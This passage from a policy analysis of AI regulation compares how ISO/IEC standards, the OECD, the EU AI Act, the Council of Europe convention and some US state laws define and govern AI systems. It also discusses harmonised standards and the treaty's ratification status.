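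The authors soften their claim by giving states a "broad margin of appreciation" to decide when they understand a risk well enough to regulate it. That much discretion would make it difficult to show that a particular government had broken the law. More practically, the authors demand that governments assess whether their laws are ready for AI and report the results to UN human rights bodies. In *Lessons and consequences of the failure to regulate AI*, a shorter version for a general audience on OpenGlobalRights, they are blunter and see no legitimate case for waiting.

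Neither text discusses ISO, IEC or technical standards for AI. But the article uses the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's definition of regulation as control that public bodies exercise through "rules, standards, or other means" and that gets its legitimacy from its link to state institutions. An ISO standard does not meet that definition until a government adopts it. This implies that a state could not meet its human rights duties by leaving AI to ISO, though Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa do not draw that conclusion. They also mention that soft law can serve as an interim measure before a treaty, which is close to the later idea of para-regulation.

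### Five options for Australia

The United States Studies Centre report argues much less strongly that governments must act. It assumes that Australia's government did not want broad new AI laws in 2023 and sets out five options, some of which could be combined.

| Option | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Australia keeps access to AI from both China and the West | Courts have to develop the rules case by case |
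| Promote voluntary foreign frameworks, such as NIST's, and join Western initiatives | Australia shows its alignment but can still buy from anyone | The public gets little protection, in a country with no national bill of rights |
| Favour AI that follows Australian or international standards | Protection improves, and international standards make trade easier | Buyers have fewer systems to choose from |
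| Let the states experiment | Governments can compare approaches while the best one is unknown | Rules may clash, for example on self-driving cars |
| Pass binding rules | The law can protect people directly | Early rules may restrict innovation or the supply of AI systems |

The last option has three versions. Australia could require risk assessments, as Canada does for its federal government's automated decisions. It could align itself with the EU, which would help only if the EU's rules succeeded. Or it could write rules for industries where it is a world leader, such as mining and higher education, and hope other countries copy them.

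The report describes itself as "agnostic" and does not choose. This fits poorly with the 2022 article, under which doing nothing could breach international law. The difference may be because the report was meant to advise a government that did not want to legislate.

The report does connect regulation to the legitimacy of standards in one place, where it notes that comprehensive legislation on the Canadian model would need existing standards for assessing risks and more public involvement in writing them. Australia has since tried to help its neighbours take part in setting standards. Its foreign affairs department funded *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024), a guide for Indo-Pacific policymakers and technologists.

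## Has later law followed the ISO/IEC standard?

Lawmakers have mostly taken their definition of AI from the OECD, not from ISO/IEC 22989. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024, define an AI system in nearly the words that the OECD adopted in November 2023, sixteen months after ISO/IEC 22989 came out. ISO and IEC have had more success with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organisation manages its AI, which at least two American states have named in legislation.

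The standards bodies had expected their vocabulary to matter to lawmakers. In a summary of how regulators use standards, JTC 1 (2023), the parent committee of SC 42, gave AI as an example of a field that needs shared concepts first. It described terminology standards as "a pre-existing tool to establish the regulation itself". Bello y Villarino had made a similar prediction, but he considered this a problem rather than a service to policymakers, as JTC 1 did.

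### OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

The OECD's recommendation came before the ISO/IEC standard. It dates from May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that includes Brazil, India and Mexico, also based its work on the recommendation. The United States Studies Centre report calls the OECD principles "moderately influential" within several countries. The OECD can enforce them only through a mild form of peer review.

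Far more states back UNESCO's recommendation of November 2021, but according to the report, its legal form "significantly diminishes its importance". It also gives legislators little to copy, because UNESCO chose not to define AI. Instead, it describes AI systems by their ability to process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

The report focused more on the Council of Europe, where governments had told a committee in June 2022 to "proceed speedily" with a binding treaty. Countries outside Europe would be able to join, so the treaty might become global. But in 2023 the report described the practical relevance of all these initiatives as "relatively limited".

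UNESCO's text gives no definition, so it doesn't contradict Bello y Villarino's claim that only ISO and IEC had produced a global text, at least if he meant a text of shared technical concepts. But "only" is still too strong, because the OECD had published a definition of an AI system three years before ISO and IEC did, and its principles had the G20's support. The report also suggests that UNESCO's text could in theory become the basis for "truly global foundational standards", which implies that the existing standards fell short of that.

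### Four definitions of an AI system

The definitions of an AI system in the two legal texts are much closer to the OECD's revised definition than to the one in ISO/IEC 22989. If the standard had set boundaries for later law, its influence should be easiest to see in this definition, because it determines what a law on AI covers.

| Element | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | OECD (revised 2023) | EU AI Act (2024) | Council of Europe convention (2024) |
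|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Engineered | Machine-based | Machine-based | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference from inputs | Not in the definition | Required | Required | Required |
| Examples of outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same as OECD | Same as OECD |
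| Effect on surroundings | Not in the definition | Outputs "can influence" physical or virtual environments | Same as OECD | Outputs "may influence" them |
| Autonomy | A note mentions varying levels of automation | Varies between systems | Varying levels, by design | Varies between systems |
| Change after deployment | Not in the definition | Varies between systems | Possible but not required | Varies between systems |

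All four definitions cover an AI system that reads hospital scans, so their differences matter mainly in less obvious cases. A hospital might, for example, rank its waiting list with a points formula that its doctors wrote. The software produces recommendations for objectives set by people, so the ISO definition, read literally, might cover it. The other three definitions require the system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

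The reference to human-defined objectives creates the opposite difficulty. A hospital chatbot built on a language model may pursue objectives learned in training that nobody wrote down. A definition that includes "implicit" objectives covers this case better. The OECD revised its definition to keep it technically accurate, and mentioned generative AI as one of the developments it had in mind.

### Where the legal definitions came from

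According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the convention's drafters drew their definition from the OECD's revision of November 2023, partly because they wanted terminology to match worldwide. The report does not bind anyone who interprets the treaty, but it is good evidence of which texts the drafters consulted.

The AI Act's preamble is less specific, calling for a definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations on AI, which could mean the OECD, ISO or both. The wording of the Act's definition points to the OECD. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition. Like the OECD's, their definition includes implicit objectives, requires inference and lists the same outputs in the same order.

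An earlier version of the Act was much closer to the ISO standard. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate software that generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". But the OECD had already used that phrase in 2019, and ISO and IEC published their definition only in 2022. SC 42 had been drafting since 2018, so it is unclear from the dates alone who borrowed from whom. The ISO definition may well come from the OECD's original one, which the OECD has since replaced.

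ISO/IEC 22989 had some early influence. In its January 2023 framework, NIST described an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" and credited both the OECD and ISO/IEC 22989. In June 2023, the Australian government published a discussion paper that defined AI in almost exactly the ISO wording. By September 2024, though, the government was telling federal agencies, in its policy on the use of AI in government, to apply the OECD's definition. None of these documents is a law, but the Australian change suggests that officials did not find it hard to drop the ISO wording.

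This counts against Bello y Villarino's claim about ISO/IEC 22989 more than against the general idea of para-regulation. As he expected, a non-binding text did shape a treaty and a major statute. But governments had adopted this text, so the complaint that private bodies were making choices for states applies to it much less. The complaint about representation still has some force, since the OECD's members are mostly rich countries.

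The OECD could also revise its definition faster than SC 42 could amend its standard. It updated the definition four years after adopting it, in time for both sets of negotiators to use the new version. SC 42's first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 is not due until 2027, and both negotiated texts are already final.

### Which ISO/IEC standards suit the AI Act?

Besides defining AI systems, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and keep records. Harmonised standards are meant to supply much of the detail, which gave ISO and IEC another chance to influence European law.

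In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects. The two organisations were free to adopt international texts and had already begun to do so. They adopted ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, which describes systems that use machine learning, and in 2024 they added ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks. Adoption alone does not give these texts legal effect under the AI Act.

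*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, explains why much of the international standards work does not suit the Act. Its main objection is that ISO and IEC standards tend to protect the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The brief does not officially represent the Commission's view.

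ISO and the AI Act also define "risk" differently. ISO's usual definition, which its AI risk guide uses, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A hospital following the ISO approach might record an AI scan reader's poor results for an ethnic minority as a threat to the hospital's reputation or budget. Under the Act, the missed tumours count as harm even if the hospital itself is unaffected. A hospital could reach the same result under the ISO definition by making patient safety one of its objectives, but the definition does not require it to.

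The brief finds similar problems with data and quality management:

| Subject | What ISO and IEC offer | What the brief wants from European standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Guidance centred on the organisation | Tests showing that a provider has dealt with foreseeable risks to people |
| Data | Governance that supports an organisation's goals | Checks on bias and representativeness, matched to the risks of the system |
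| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001, with some reusable clauses | A system covering the whole life of the product, including after sale |
| Transparency | A taxonomy that could be a "solid foundation" | Specific requirements built on it |
| Cybersecurity | The ISO/IEC 27000 series for ordinary IT security | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |

The form of the international texts is also an obstacle, because a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. A provider needs definite requirements to comply with. The brief adds that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

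CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, is therefore writing the central standards itself. By late 2024 it had listed 37 activities, some of which adopt international standards. The Joint Research Centre expected a smaller group of "home-grown" documents to contain most of the general requirements and to refer to other standards where useful. In October 2025, prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management for the AI Act, became the first of this group to go out for public comment.

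The work has been slow. According to the brief, experts often struggled to agree even on what a new standard should cover, "testing the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. The brief called for the standards to be published well before August 2026, when the Act as adopted would apply to most high-risk systems, with another year for AI inside products that already need outside safety checks. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let delayed drafts skip their final formal vote if they did well in the public enquiry. This saves months but gives national bodies one fewer chance to object, so Bello y Villarino's criticism of decision-making may become more relevant to Europe too.

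In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission's willingness to delay the law for standards is a sign of how much the Act depends on them.

The delay lets standards bodies influence when the law takes effect, which is different from setting its boundaries. On substance, the law has mostly influenced the standards. The Act determines which parts of the ISO and IEC work Europe can use, and the vocabulary is most likely to matter for terms that the Act leaves undefined.

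### American state laws that cite ISO/IEC 42001

Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required organisations that use high-risk AI to run a reasonable risk management programme. They could look to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable recognised framework to judge what was reasonable. Following one of these could also help a company defend itself if it found and corrected a violation. The legislature later postponed the law amid attempts to rewrite it.

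Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is narrower. Where AI controls critical infrastructure, the operator must write a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework, ISO's AI management standard or another recognised framework.

These laws show that legislation can cite a private AI standard by name, in Colorado's case within months of the standard's publication. The standard has limited power under them, because a company can choose NIST's framework instead. The laws cite ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, so any influence of ISO/IEC 22989 is indirect, through the terms that ISO/IEC 42001 borrows from it. Colorado's definition of an AI system is worded very much like the OECD's, including the reference to explicit or implicit objectives. A Colorado hospital could therefore use the OECD's concept to decide whether the law covers its scan reader, and an ISO standard to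 decide how to manage it.

### The Bletchley summit and the Council of Europe treaty

The two Lowy Institute commentaries on international AI policy compare texts that governments have agreed on, and neither mentions ISO/IEC 22989. One of them, *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, finds that the declaration from the November 2023 summit made no advance on the UNESCO and OECD texts. It describes a side agreement to cooperate on testing leading companies' models as more promising, if the companies really gave access. It predicted that US and EU rules would have more direct consequences than the summit.

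The Lowy Institute's *A first step on the long road to global AI regulation* (2024) is more favourable to the Council of Europe convention, which opened for signature that September. It calls the treaty perhaps the best example of a global initiative to make AI consistent with human rights, and says it offers "broad parameters" for regulation. Governments that join must assess the risks of AI in the public sector and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

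The commentary also describes weaknesses in the treaty, which sets low minimum requirements, has no proper enforcement, and excludes national security. It gives states more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The text follows what the United States and the EU could both accept, which the commentary describes as the treaty's greatest strength and perhaps its greatest weakness.

Some of this quickly became outdated. According to the commentary, the United States already met the main requirement through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The commentary described Asia as "notably absent", though Japan signed in February 2025. It found no serious argument for Australia to delay, but Australia has still not signed.

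The treaty was supposed to enter into force in 2025, but it had not done so by late October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (eucrim, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

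The EU's ratification links the treaty to technical standards. The treaty lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A company selling a scan reader in Europe may therefore meet principles from a human rights treaty by following a harmonised standard on risk or data. The committee writing that standard would fill in the details of an international obligation that states had already accepted, whereas Bello y Villarino expected the standard to come first.
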